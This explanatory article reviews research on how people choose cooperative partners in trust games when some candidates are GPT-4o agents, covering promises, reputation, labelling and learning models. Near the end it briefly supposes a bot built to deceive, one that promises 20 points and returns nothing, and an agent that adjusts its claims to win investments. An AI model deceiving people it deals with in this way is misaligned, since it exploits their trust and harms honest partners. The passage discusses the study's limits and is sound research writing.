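# How people choose cooperative partners when some candidates are AI agents: reputation, communication and trust

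## Partner selection and the games used to study it

Partner selection means choosing whom to cooperate with. Until recently the candidates were nearly always people. A shop owner who needs a catalogue translated may now get two replies to her advertisement, one from a freelance translator and one from an AI agent, a program that writes its own messages and delivers the work. She has to pay in advance, may never deal with either again, and has little to go on except the two replies. People already make such choices. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) note that assistants like ChatGPT are replacing freelancers in translation, coding and writing, and that some people consult a language model instead of a human expert on legal or health questions.

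Experimenters study this kind of choice with games played for real money, in which one player, the selector, chooses a partner from competing candidates. In everyday life, a customer may prefer an AI agent because it is cheaper or faster, or avoid it because its last translation was poor. In a game, every candidate costs the same and does the same job, so the selector's preference must come from what she expects of the candidates or how she feels about them.

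### Leaving a partner and punishing one

A person whose partner cheats can punish the cheater, hoping for better behavior next time, or leave and find someone else. Researchers on the evolution of cooperation call punishing or rewarding a current partner "partner control" and picking or leaving a partner "partner choice".

In *To Punish or to Leave*, Martin and Cushman (2015) tested whether people apply the same standard when they reward or punish a partner as when they decide whether to keep one. One player split $4 with another by rolling one of two dice. The selfish die had a two-in-three chance of giving the roller everything and a one-in-three chance of an even split, and the fair die had the reverse odds. The roller's choice of die therefore showed what they wanted, but the roll determined the split. Afterward, 31 of the other players could add or take away up to $2 of the roller's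 money. Fourteen of them responded to the choice of die and 14 to the result of the roll. Another 31 could keep the roller for a second round or switch to a new one, and 24 of them responded to the choice of die and eight to the result.

Martin and Cushman's explanation is that punishment serves to teach, and even an accident can teach a lesson, whereas choosing a partner requires predicting how someone will behave, and intentions predict that better than luck does. The samples were small and consisted of students, and the two versions also differed in length (one round against two), so the exact split deserves little weight. The idea that choosing a partner involves prediction is still useful because it raises the question of what people can use to predict how a machine will behave.

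The two categories overlap in practice. As *Biological trade and markets* points out, a deserted partner suffers much as he would from a defection, so the freedom to leave also disciplines partners. In many laboratory games, however, the experimenter assigns partners, and players can neither choose nor leave them. *Why humans might help strangers* contrasts this restriction with ordinary life. Games with assigned partners measure how people treat a partner, but not whether they would have chosen that partner.

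### The trust game and the prisoner's dilemma

Most of the experiments on people and machines use one of two older games.

In the trust game, one player may send money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to return. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes a common version. Both players start with $10. The first player sends any amount *x* of it, and the second receives 3*x* and returns an amount *y*. The first player's willingness to send money is trust, and the fraction *y*/(3*x*) measures the second player's trustworthiness. The first player makes a profit if this fraction exceeds one third, because the money sent is tripled. Among people the average fraction is 0.372, according to the meta-analysis the paper uses as its human baseline, so an average dollar sent brings back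 about $1.12.

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players move at the same time and have the same options. Suppose each can give up 1 point so that the other gains 3. A player who gives up the point cooperates, and one who keeps it defects.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | you 2, other 2 | you −1, other 3 |
| **You defect** | you 3, other −1 | you 0, other 0 |

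Defecting earns a player 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does, but if both defect, they earn nothing instead of the 2 points each they would have earned by cooperating. When the same two players meet repeatedly and neither knows which round will be the last, each can respond to a defection by defecting later, so cooperation can become the better plan even for a selfish player. Players can't retaliate this way if they play only one round or meet a new partner every round.

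A player who defects in the prisoner's dilemma may be greedy, or may only fear that the other player will defect. The trust game separates these motives because the receiver already holds the money when deciding how much to return, and so has no reason to fear what the sender will do.

### The selection game in numbers

Jiang and colleagues added a second receiver to the trust game, making it a choice of whom to trust rather than just whether to trust. Each round has one selector and two candidates. The selector holds 10 points and may send one question to both candidates. Each candidate writes a reply, and all three players see both replies. The selector then gives the 10 points to one candidate or keeps them. If a candidate receives the points, they triple to 30, and the candidate returns *r* of them, a whole number from 0 to 30. The other candidate gets nothing. Both candidates set *r*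 before they know whom the selector has picked, so the experimenter also learns what an unchosen candidate would have returned.

| Course of the round | Selector | Selected candidate | Other candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector keeps the points | 10 | (none) | 0 |
| Selector invests, *r* = 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Selector invests, *r* = 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Selector invests, *r* = 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
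| Selector invests, *r* = 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

An investment always creates 20 new points. The selected candidate returns *r* points and keeps 30 − *r*, so the return affects only how the points are divided. A selector who cares about money should invest if she expects at least one candidate to return more than 10, and pick the candidate she expects to return more.

If everyone is selfish and plays a single round, we can solve the game by working backward from the last move. A candidate's return matters only if the selector has picked him, and then every point he returns is a point he loses. He can't use a high *r* to attract her, because she doesn't see it before she decides. So he returns nothing. A selector who foresees this keeps her 10 points, both candidates get nothing, and the three miss out on 20 points they could have shared.

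People cooperate more than selfish players would. Jiang and colleagues ran fifteen all-human groups in which each selector met a new pair of candidates every round. Candidates returned an average of 12.32 of the 30 points (41%), and selectors invested in about 93% of rounds. Selectors expected an average return of 12.81 points, close to the actual figure. When they invested, they chose the more profitable candidate about three quarters of the time, which is better than chance. Something in the messages people exchange, or in what they bring to the game, sustains this cooperation.

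Selfish candidates could cooperate too if the rules made each candidate announce his *r* in advance and honour it. A single candidate would announce 11, just enough to beat the 10 points the selector already has, and would keep 19. With two candidates, if A announces 11, B can announce 12 and keep 18 points instead of getting nothing, which gives A reason to announce 13. If tied candidates have an even chance of being chosen, the outbidding stops only at 28 points or above. At 28, each candidate can expect 1 point (half of the 2 he would keep), and raising his offer to 29 would bring him the same 1 point for certain. Competition therefore moves nearly the whole gain to the selector.

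### Competition for the place

Biological market theory holds that animals, like traders, compete by offering more to those who choose among them. *Biological Markets* (Noë and Hammerstein, 1994) illustrates this with two invented species. A snake guards her eggs in the desert and needs shade for them, which a bird nesting with her can provide with its tail. The bird needs the snake's protection and would lay six eggs under it, but growing a short tail reduces that number by the equivalent of one egg, and growing a long tail reduces it by three. The snake raises two eggs without a bird, four with a short-tailed bird and six with a long-tailed one.

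With a single bird in the neighbourhood, the snake accepts it whatever the length of its tail, since four eggs are better than two, so the bird grows the short tail. With two birds and one nest, the snake can pick the bird with the longer tail. If both birds grow short tails, each has an even chance of the nest and expects 3 − 1 = 2 eggs. If both grow long tails, each expects 3 − 3 = 0. If the tails differ, the long-tailed bird gets the nest and 6 − 3 = 3 eggs, while the other ends up with −1. These are the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma table above. The dilemma is between the two birds, and to "defect" is to grow a longer tail than the rival, which benefits the snake.

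The example depends on Noë and Hammerstein's explicit assumption that there is no cheating. A bird cannot take back a tail it has grown, so the snake sees exactly what she will get. They contrast their approach with research based on the prisoner's dilemma, where the main question is how to stop a given partner from cheating, and they suggest that later models should treat the two problems together. The selection game does this by having candidates compete as the birds do, but letting them show the selector only a sentence.

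Among people, the same competition can take the form of generosity. *Biological trade and markets* credits the biologist Roberts with the term "competitive altruism" for trying to attract partners by looking like the most generous person around. Generosity is then judged against rivals, so if one candidate becomes much more generous, an ordinary amount starts to look mean. *Strategies for cooperation in biological markets, especially for humans* (2013) concludes that people compete over relative generosity and may even attack or suppress the helpfulness of others.

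Experimental evidence is mixed for competitive altruism, the idea that people become more generous when they compete to be chosen as partners. In *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans*, Barclay and Willer (2007) let two people each donate up to $10 to a common pot, which the experimenter doubled and split evenly between them. A third person then played with one of the two, who was either assigned at random or chosen by the third person. Barclay and Willer concluded that partner choice led people to compete through generosity. *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* also reports more cooperation when players could be selected by others. But in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022) found that people helped more when somebody watched them, with no clear further increase when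 the watcher could also choose between them. The watchers did prefer the bigger helper for a later trust game. So selectors do seem to reward generosity, but it is less certain that competing to be chosen makes candidates more generous.

### Words that cost nothing

The replies in the selection game are cheap talk, which means that sending them doesn't affect anyone's payoff directly and doesn't commit the sender to anything. Cheap talk can be informative when sender and receiver want the same thing, but here they don't. A candidate who plans to return 15 points and one who plans to return nothing both want to be picked, and both can type "I'll give you half". If there is no penalty for lying, the promise is uninformative and a sensible selector ignores it.

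Competition between senders can also change what their offers mean. *Communication in context* (Casella, Kartik and colleagues, 2018) reports what is probably the all-human experiment closest to the selection game. A sender names the amount she will give out of $10, and the receiver then decides whether to play with her or take a safe $2. In one treatment he hears from a single sender, in the other from two rivals. Over all laboratory rounds, rivalry raised the average offer from $4.90 to $5.90, but it had no significant effect on what senders gave, what receivers expected or how willing receivers were to play. With one sender, an offer of $6 was a warning sign, because the sender gave nothing in more than half of those cases. With two senders, a $6 offer meant about what a $5 offer meant with one, that the sender intended to share fairly. Casella and colleagues conclude that the meaning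 of offers had shifted and that both sides understood this, so they hesitate to call the inflated offers deception.

Agranov, Dasgupta and Schotter (2022), in *Trust Me*, found worse outcomes in a different game. Competition between senders led to a great deal of lying, which receivers failed to detect, and did not make the players better off overall. The results for Jiang and colleagues' human-only groups fall somewhere in between. Candidates made a promise about their return in 60% of their replies and often broke it, especially in later rounds. Selectors believed the promises at first but learned over the rounds to expect less. This discounting works only if selectors know how much to discount, which may depend on who is speaking.

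### Promises, costly signals and reputation

Promises between people increase cooperation more than the theory of cheap talk predicts. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, used a trust game with two moves. Player A can stay out, and then both get $5. If A goes in, player B can either keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. If B rolls, B gets $10 and A gets $12 with probability 5/6 and nothing otherwise, an average of $10. A selfish B would never roll, and messages don't change the payoffs. But when B could first write A a note, the share of B players who rolled rose from 44% to 67%, and the share of pairs in which A went in and B rolled rose from 20% to 50%. Notes from A to B made no such difference. Across the two treatments with notes from B, 79% of those who had made a promise rolled, against 33% of those who had not. This gap overstates the effect of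 a promise, since people who mean to cooperate may also be more willing to promise it. The comparison between sessions with and without notes avoids this problem.

Charness and Dufwenberg's explanation is guilt. Let τ be the probability of a roll that B thinks A is counting on, and let γ measure how sensitive B is to guilt. If B lets A down he gains $14 but suffers guilt of 10γτ, so he rolls when

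14 − 10γτ < 10, that is, when γτ > 0.4.

A person with γ = 1 rolls if he believes that A puts the chance of his rolling above 40%. With γ = 0.5, the threshold is 80%. A promise makes B more likely to roll by raising τ, since B knows that A now expects more of him. Consistent with this, B players who rolled gave higher estimates of A's expectations than those who did not. Charness and Dufwenberg acknowledge that the causation could run the other way, because someone who has decided to cooperate may assume that others expected it. People may also keep promises because they dislike lying itself, though the paper's regression gave this explanation little support.

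In *Teams Promise But Do Not Deliver*, Nielsen, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2017) had small teams play a similar game. Teams promised to cooperate as often as individuals did but then failed to keep their word, and receivers trusted promises from both at similar rates. This suggests that people may misplace their trust when they treat one kind of partner as they would another.

A costly signal is an act that benefits only people who have the quality it advertises, so others have no reason to copy it, whether or not they have a conscience. Barclay and Willer treat public generosity as such a signal, because giving money away in front of others makes much more sense for someone who wants long cooperative relationships than for someone who plans to cheat their first partner. In a game where players exchange only text, the closest thing to a costly signal is effort. A careful answer takes a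 person time, which a selector might read as a sign of good faith. It is a weak sign, though, because a cheat who stands to gain 30 points can also spend a minute on a reply.

Reputation lets people judge a candidate by past conduct. It can support indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have treated others well, and it gives even a selfish candidate a reason to behave well. Jiang and colleagues excluded individual reputation from their game by keeping players anonymous, so nobody could recognise a candidate from an earlier round. Selectors could still form a group reputation, which is the return they come to expect from candidates in general, or from people and bots separately if they can tell them apart. Group reputation is a weak incentive because a candidate who returns 20 points gives up all 20 himself, while any trust this earns is shared by his whole group.

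### What an LLM agent changes

An LLM agent consists of a large language model, which is a neural network that produces text in response to text, and an ordinary program around it. The program describes the situation to the model in words and turns the model's answer into a message or a move. Jiang and colleagues used the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In each round, their program gave the model the rules, a short invented personality and the selector's question, and passed its answer on as the candidate's reply. The program then gave the model the same material plus that reply and asked how many points to return, as a whole number from 0 to 30. The instructions contained no advice on strategy. They also contained no record of earlier rounds, so the bots could not learn from them. Unlike bots that follow a fixed rule, such as "cooperate until the other player defects", these bots could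 answer open questions.

Models change quickly, so an experiment on the quirks of one model would soon be out of date. Jiang and colleagues therefore focused on three features that they expect later models to share, each of which disrupts something people rely on to cooperate. One is the length of messages. A model can write four considerate sentences as easily as four words, so people can't judge it as a partner by the effort its messages seem to show.

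Bots also tend to be steadier than people. A person may return 15 points in one round and nothing in the next, after a disappointment or on a whim, while a model under constant instructions tends to behave much the same each time. Bots built on the same model also resemble each other, which makes group reputation far more informative for bots than for people. A selector who has dealt with one such bot has learned a good deal about the rest, provided that she can recognise them.

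The remaining feature is agreeableness. In *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, a shorter account of their experiments, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) attribute it to developers who want beneficial systems and to the human raters whose judgements steer the training and who may favour kind answers. An agreeable agent can be generous even when it has no rival to outbid, and can keep a promise even if it would feel no guilt about breaking it. It may keep its promise simply because the program includes the promise in the prompt that asks for the number. How people respond to its promises is a separate question. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment on conversation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, warns that communication with a language model may work through different mechanisms than communication among people, or may not work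 at all.

Agreeableness is also the least secure of the three assumptions. Jiang and colleagues gave the same instructions to five other leading models and report very similar behaviour. Yan and colleagues showed each of 20 models five past exchanges from a trust game and asked what fraction the next receiver would return. They generated five new exchanges from the answer and repeated this until the answers settled on the model's default expectation. GPT-4.1 came closest to the human distribution, while GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast settled below the human average of 0.372. A model that expects little of others may not give little itself, although GPT-4.1's default expectation did predict its own returns slightly better than the human figures could. A company that deploys an agent can also instruct it to drive a hard bargain, so results from studies of generous bots may not apply to it.

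### What might happen in mixed groups

If bots return more than people do and selectors notice, the market theory predicts that selectors will give their points to bots instead of human candidates. Human candidates might then imitate the bots, either by returning more or by copying their long, courteous messages without being generous. A selector who receives several generous returns from bots she mistakes for people may also overestimate how generous people are, and will then trust the wrong candidates. Jiang and colleagues add that new norms of partner selection may emerge in the long run, which is harder to observe in an experiment of ten or twenty rounds.

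The selection game can distinguish these predictions because it records three measures in every round. The selector's choice shows whether some candidates are crowding out others. Her stated expectations show what she believes about each candidate. The human candidates' returns and messages show whether they have changed their conduct. These measures can change independently. For example, a selector can believe that a bot would return more and still choose a person.

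Better bots may also gain no advantage, either because selectors fail to notice that the group contains both humans and bots, or because they recognise the bots and avoid them. The tendency to cooperate less with partners known to be machines is called the "machine penalty", and in their shorter account Jiang and colleagues apply the term to selectors who pass over labelled bots. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) summarises an experiment with assigned partners, in which 3,552 participants showed less trust, cooperation, fairness and coordination when they knew that the other player was a language model.

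People may choose AI candidates less often because they expect less of them, which experience could correct, or because they have a dislike of machines that persists even when the machines give good returns. This selection penalty also depends on people knowing which candidates are machines. An experiment without labels therefore removes most of the penalty, but selectors must then work out from messages and returns alone that there are different kinds of candidates.

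## Choosing between people and AI agents that are not labelled

Jiang and colleagues ran the selection game in three studies with 975 people from the UK and the USA, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In Study 1, they compared all-human groups with groups that also contained bots, without telling the players about the bots. In Study 2, they told all players at the start that some candidates might be bots, and in half of the groups an icon marked the bots. Study 3 repeated this design with more rounds.

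| Study | Candidates | Bots labelled | Players told that bots might be present | Human players | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People only | (none) | No | 225 | 9 |
| 1 | People and bots | No | No | 150 | 9 |
| 2 | People and bots | No | Yes | 150 | 10 |
| 2 | People and bots | Yes | Yes | 150 | 10 |
| 3 | People and bots | No | Yes | 150 | 18 |
| 3 | People and bots | Yes | Yes | 150 | 18 |

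The mixed groups of Study 1 and the unlabelled groups of Study 2 show how people choose partners over about ten rounds when they have to work out for themselves which candidates are AI agents.

### How a group played

Each group of 15 players had five selectors and ten candidates. In the mixed groups, five of the candidates were bots running on GPT-4o and everyone else was a person. Players got their roles at random and kept them throughout. People in Studies 1 and 2 received £4 for taking part and a bonus of up to £9, based on the points they earned in three randomly drawn rounds.

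Each round followed the usual rules of the selection game (one question, two replies visible to all three players, then the decisions). The two candidates were drawn at random, and no selector faced the same pair twice. After the decisions, the selector stated how much she expected each candidate to return, and the candidates guessed her choice. The screen then showed everyone's decisions, including what the rejected candidate would have returned.

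Selectors therefore got more feedback than people usually do. They could compare the two candidates after every round, whereas a customer who hires a translator never finds out how well the other applicant would have done. With five people and five bots as candidates, 25 of the 45 possible pairs contain one of each, so if pairs are random, a selector chooses between a person and a bot in about five rounds out of nine.

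Players in a group influence one another, so their decisions are not independent. Jiang and colleagues therefore treated each group's average as a single observation. With 15 groups per condition, a comparison between two conditions uses 30 observations and can reliably detect only large differences. Study 1 also matched players as soon as they were free, so quick players completed more rounds than slow ones, and the analysis uses only the first nine rounds each person played.

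### Generous bots and their long replies

In the mixed groups of Study 1, bots returned an average of 19.1 of the 30 points, while human candidates returned 11.4. A selector who invested her 10 points nearly doubled them with a typical bot but gained little with a typical person.

Bots were also a safer choice because their returns varied less. Within a round, the variance of returns was about 11 among the bots in a group and about 42 among the people, or standard deviations of roughly 3.4 and 6.5 points. With those spreads, bots would rarely return less than the 10 points a selector could have kept, while people often would.

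Selectors could use the length of the replies to tell bots from people. Bots wrote 120 characters on average and people wrote 48, even though the bots' instructions, according to Jiang and colleagues' conference paper, asked for no more than one sentence. Jiang and colleagues also tried to predict each return from the length of the reply, whether it contained a promise and how much it promised. They fitted a formula to 14 of the 15 groups, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until they had tested it on every group. The predictions tracked the bots' returns but explained little of the variation in people's.

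Human candidates saw their rivals' replies and returns but did not copy the bots. They wrote about as much as candidates in the people-only groups and returned slightly less, 11.4 points against 12.3. This difference could easily be due to chance. With so few groups, the data are compatible with anything from a drop of about 2.6 points to a rise of about 0.7, so the bots may have made people a little less generous, and there is no sign that they made people much more generous.

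### Whom selectors chose

In the mixed groups of Study 1, selectors invested in a person in 45% of rounds and in a bot in 41%, and kept their points in the rest. The difference could easily be due to chance. In the conference version, Jiang and colleagues report that selectors chose people 53% of the time, a figure from the same data that counts only the rounds in which the selector invested.

About 22% of random pairs consist of two people, so even a selector who always wanted a bot could have picked one in at most about 78% of rounds. Actual selectors picked bots far less often than that.

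Selectors in the mixed groups also made the best available choice less often than those in the people-only groups. Jiang and colleagues call a choice optimal if neither of the other two options would have paid the selector more. Selectors chose optimally in 68% of rounds in the people-only groups and 57% in the mixed groups, a difference that is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Selectors in the mixed groups still earned more, since even someone who picks at random will often end up with a generous bot, but they missed more opportunities to increase their earnings further.

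A selector could have found many of these opportunities with a simple rule: always invest in whoever writes the longer reply. In the mixed groups, she would have picked a bot in 95% of the rounds that offered one, and the more profitable candidate in 76% of all rounds. The real selectors reached about 63% on both measures in the second half of the game, when they had some experience. For picking bots, that is no better than chance. A selector who always invested and chose between the candidates at random would have reached about 64%, because some of those rounds offered two bots.

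The rule is much easier to see in hindsight than during the game. It did no better than the selectors' own judgement in the people-only groups, so experience with human partners gives no reason to try it. Selectors did not favour longer replies either. When they invested, they picked the longer one no more than half the time.

Message length could also easily stop being a useful cue. It worked here because the bots happened to write longer messages than people and to be more generous. A company can instruct its agent to write briefly, and a stingy person can write a long message. If selectors started to reward length, both people and companies with agents would have a reason to make their messages longer.

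At the end of Study 1, 83% of participants in the mixed groups believed that their group had contained at least one bot, but 55% of participants in the people-only groups wrongly believed the same. Such a general suspicion is of little use to a selector, who needs to know which of two candidates is the bot and whether the bot is likely to be the better partner.

### Promises that selectors learned to discount

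Selectors mostly asked about one of three things: how many points a candidate would return, why they should choose that candidate, or what the candidate was like as a person (for example, their favourite colour). Those who asked about points predicted returns most accurately and came closest to the highest payoff they could have earned. The question itself may help, because both people and bots were most likely to make a promise when asked about points. But more careful players may also be more likely to ask it.

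Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the number of points promised from the replies. They told it to count only specific promises, so a vague assurance of fairness should not be included. In the people-only groups, candidates often returned less than they had promised, and selectors learned to discount their promises.

This adjustment led selectors to underestimate bots in the mixed groups, because bots returned what they promised. Selectors couldn't distinguish a bot that promised 20 points and would return 20 from a person who promised 20 and would return less, so they discounted both promises as they would a person's. They learned to trust bots' promises only in groups with labels.

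### What selectors expected

Selectors' stated expectations differed little between the two types. In the mixed groups of Study 1, they expected 13.7 points from bots and 12.8 from people, a gap of less than one point when the real gap was nearly eight. The difference in expectations just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), though selectors may have begun to notice something. On average, they underestimated bots by 5.4 points and overestimated people by 1.4.

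The error about people grew during the game. According to the conference version by Jiang and colleagues, selectors began with fairly accurate expectations:

| Human candidates in mixed groups | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Return that selectors expected | 11.8 | 13.7 |
| Actual return | 12.9 | 9.7 |
| Error | −1.0 | +4.0 |

In the mixed groups, selectors' expectations of people rose by 1.9 points while people's actual returns fell by 3.1. More than half of the change in the error therefore came from people becoming less generous without selectors noticing. Candidates in the people-only groups also returned less in the second half of the game, but selectors' expectations fell with the returns. The obvious explanation is that the bots' generosity kept selectors' opinion of people from falling in the mixed groups.

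### Two kinds of candidates and one expectation

Jiang and colleagues call this misattribution, meaning that selectors credited people with generosity that came from bots and blamed bots for the failings of people. To describe how it could arise, they adapted the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard formula for learning from outcomes:

belief ← belief + α(outcome − belief)

The difference in brackets is the surprise. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far the belief moves in response. A person with α = 0 never changes her belief, while a person with α = 1 expects the most recent outcome to happen again.

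In the adapted version, a selector has two beliefs, *H* about what human candidates return and *B* about what bots return. When she invests in a person who returns *R* points, both beliefs can change:

*H* ← *H* + α_hh (*R* − *H*)

*B* ← *B* + α_hb (*R* − *H*)

When she invests in a bot that returns *R* points, the surprise depends on what she expected of bots:

*B* ← *B* + α_bb (*R* − *B*)

*H* ← *H* + α_bh (*R* − *B*)

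The first letter after each α stands for the type of candidate she invested in, and the second for the type she updates her belief about. α_hb and α_bh are both zero if she keeps her beliefs about people and bots completely separate, and all four rates are equal if she makes no distinction between them.

In an invented example, one selector distinguishes between people and bots and another does not. Both start by expecting 12 points from everybody and have a learning rate of 0.3. The first person they invest in returns 8 points, 4 fewer than expected, so each selector lowers her expectation for people by 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, to 10.8. The selector who makes no distinction also lowers her expectation for bots to 10.8, although she has learned nothing about bots. The table continues the example for three more rounds.

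| Return | No distinction: belief about everyone | Types kept apart: belief about people | Types kept apart: belief about bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| A person returns 8 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 12.0 |
| A bot returns 19 | 13.3 | 10.8 | 14.1 |
| A person returns 11 | 12.6 | 10.9 | 14.1 |
| A bot returns 19 | 14.5 | 10.9 | 15.6 |

After four rounds, the selector who keeps the types apart expects almost 5 points more from a bot than from a person, so she knows to pick a bot. The other selector has no reason to prefer either type, and she expects 14.5 points from the next person she meets, although neither of the two people she invested in returned more than 11.

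If she continues this way, her belief will stay near the average return of all the candidates she invests in. With the average returns and choice rates of Study 1, that is about 15 points, which overestimates what people return and underestimates what bots return. Real selectors made the same two errors. Their beliefs averaged less than 15, as one would expect if they started near 12 and had only nine rounds to learn.

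Jiang and colleagues fitted the model to selectors' reported expectations and tested its predictions on groups left out of the fitting. They compared it with a simpler version in which selectors have one belief about all candidates. The model with two beliefs predicted better in the labelled groups but had no advantage in the unlabelled ones. The estimated learning rates are consistent with this, since without labels, surprises from human candidates changed beliefs about bots as well as people, and surprises from bots partly carried over to beliefs about people.

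The comparison of the two models is consistent with selectors having one expectation for all candidates. This is a simpler explanation than the word "misattribution" may suggest, which is that selectors noticed two kinds of candidates and confused them. Learning a single expectation is reasonable for someone who doesn't know there are two kinds, or who suspects it but can't tell them apart.

The model leaves out the content of the replies, including the promises, and what the other candidate would have returned, although selectors saw both. In the model, beliefs change only after an investment and only in response to the selected candidate's return. It therefore summarises how selectors' expectations moved on average, but doesn't explain why they failed to connect the long replies with the high returns that followed.

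### Did selectors simply dislike the bots?

A selector might pass over a bot even though she expects a good return from it, perhaps because its polished reply annoys her. Jiang and colleagues tested for this in the conference version with a regression that predicts whether a selector picks candidate A over candidate B. The predictors are the difference between the returns she expects from the two candidates and whether one is a bot and the other a person.

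Expected returns strongly affected whom selectors chose. Each additional point that a selector expected from candidate A multiplied the odds of her choosing A by about 1.4. If she expected 5 points more from A than from candidate B, she had about an 83% chance of choosing A. Whether a candidate was a bot made almost no difference, since a selector who expected the same return from a bot and a person had an estimated chance of about 49% of choosing the bot.

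From this, Jiang and colleagues reject the idea that selectors were biased against bots, which goes a little too far. The uncertainty around the 49% runs from about 38% to 59%, so the regression rules out a strong aversion but not a moderate one. Selectors also stated their expectations after making their choice, so someone who picked a reply because she liked its tone may have reported a higher expectation to match. A bias against the bots' style would then show up in the data as low expectations of their returns.

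Still, a dislike of bots can't easily explain the whole pattern. It would not cause selectors to expect more and more from human candidates who were returning less and less, whereas the learning model predicts that expectations of people will be too high. Differences between selectors also fit the view that choices followed beliefs. Some selectors expected more from people and others more from bots, and the more a selector expected from people relative to bots, the more often she chose people. Selectors with more accurate expectations earned more.

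### Knowing that bots are present

The selectors in Study 1 had no reason to look for two kinds of candidates, so they might have done better with a warning. Study 2 tested this with its unlabelled groups, in which all players knew that some candidates could be bots controlled by AI models.

The warning seems to have made little difference. In their conference paper, Jiang and colleagues report that bots returned 18.9 points and people 11.0, and that selectors who invested chose people exactly half the time. Selectors expected 1.7 points too much from people and 4.6 points too little from bots, much like the errors of 1.4 and 5.4 points in Study 1. Even with the warning, they earned 3.9 points less on average than the best choices would have brought them. The two studies also differed in how they matched players, so comparing them could hide small effects of the warning.

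To learn that bots return more, a selector has to know which returns came from bots, and she can't know that from a general warning. She would have to guess from the reply, and if she guesses wrong, she credits the return to the wrong kind of partner. More time may help, since unlabelled bots pulled ahead of people in the later rounds of the 18-round games.

### One model with simple instructions

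All of these results come from people playing with GPT-4o. Jiang and colleagues also tested five other models. All five wrote longer replies than people did, and all except a small Mistral model returned more points, so many bots of that generation would probably have acted similarly. However, no people played with these five models, so the tests don't show whether selectors would have recognised them more easily or chosen them more often.

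The study appeared in 2025 as a conference paper and as a longer preprint. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where the experimenters work, lists no journal version among the 2026 articles in its *Publications* list. The findings about people still come from experiments that used GPT-4o.

Nobody instructed the bots to win the selectors' trust, and they could not find out which replies selectors liked, because they saw neither their rivals' replies nor earlier results. An agent that learns from its rejections might be selected more often. For instance, it might say openly that it is a bot and that bots keep their promises, if saying so attracted investments.

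More importantly, none of the bots was built to deceive. A selector who expects the same of every candidate would find it hard to avoid a bot that promises 20 points and returns nothing. After each loss she would trust all candidates a little less, including the honest ones. The experiment does not show how quickly people would learn to spot such a bot, or whether they would stop investing first.

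Finally, selectors could ask only one question and got a short answer. A language model may have more of an advantage in longer, more personal conversations. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, 2026) reports two experiments in which 492 people had text exchanges with a partner they had not chosen. When the exchange turned to emotional subjects, participants felt closer to a language model labelled as human than to actual people, apparently because the model disclosed more about itself. Feeling close to a partner differs from choosing to risk money on one, but selectors might have split their choices less evenly if they could have talked to both candidates for half an hour.

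## Choosing between people and AI agents that are labelled

In Study 2, Jiang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to labelled or unlabelled groups, so comparing the groups isolates the effect of the icons that marked the bots. Labels did not noticeably change what candidates returned. On average, bots returned 19.2 of the 30 points and people returned 12.2.

### From avoiding bots to preferring them

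Selectors who could see the icons favoured people at first but favoured bots by the end. The table combines figures from both versions of the study by Jiang and colleagues.

| Study 2, labelled groups | First two rounds | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Selectors chose a bot | 36% | 54% (second half) |
| Selectors chose a person | 53% | 39% (second half) |
| Selectors kept their points | 11% | 7% (second half) |
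| Return they expected from bots | 13.7 | 18.2 (final round) |
| Return they expected from people | 12.1 | 13.4 (final round) |

Both differences in choices are only just statistically significant (p = 0.038 early and 0.045 late), which is unsurprising with 15 groups. Study 3 produced the same reversal with new participants, which is better evidence than either p-value.

The later preference for bots was far from complete. Some pairs contained only bots or only people, so the rate at which selectors chose a bot over a person has to be inferred. The figures for the second half imply a rate between 57% and 70%.

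Low expectations can't explain why selectors were reluctant to choose bots early on. In the first two rounds, selectors expected slightly more from bots than from people, although the gap could be due to chance. If selectors adjusted their expectations to fit their choices, that would have favoured people, whom they usually picked, so it can't have produced this gap.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the reluctance to choose bots to a prior aversion to machines. Two other motives would produce the same choices. A selector may care where the money goes, since keeping 18 points gives a person a larger bonus but is of no use to a bot. Or she may prefer a familiar risk, because she has some idea how often people cheat but can only guess how often a bot would.

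It is also unclear whether the reluctance to choose bots ever went away. Suppose a selector treats every bot as if it would return 2 points less than she expects. In the first two rounds, a typical bot is then worth 11.7 points to her and a typical person 12.1, so she picks the person. By the final round, the bot is worth 16.2 points and the person 13.4, so she picks the bot, even though her reluctance is as strong as before.

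### Two running estimates

A label tells a selector which kind of candidate a return came from, so she can keep a running estimate for each.

The learning model that Jiang and colleagues fitted to selectors' expectations shows this separation between people and bots. It estimated that, in the labelled groups, selectors barely changed their beliefs about bots when a person returned more or less than expected. Unexpected returns from bots still partly affected what selectors expected of people in Study 2, but not in the longer Study 3. Selectors also came to trust bots' promises while still discounting people's.

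Better estimates made selectors better off. In the conference version, Jiang and colleagues report that selectors fell short of the best possible choices by 3.89 points a round without labels and 2.68 with them, a reduction of nearly a third (p = 0.025). These averages cover the whole game, including the early rounds in which selectors with labels avoided the better candidates.

Selectors still underestimated bots by 1.84 points in the final round. Slow learning from a low starting point could alone explain an error of this size. With the learning rate of 0.3 used in the earlier example, a selector who starts 5.5 points too low is still 1.9 points too low after investing in three bots. Labels improved beliefs about people less than beliefs about bots. Selectors in the labelled groups did not significantly overestimate people, but their error was not significantly smaller than that in the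 unlabelled groups.

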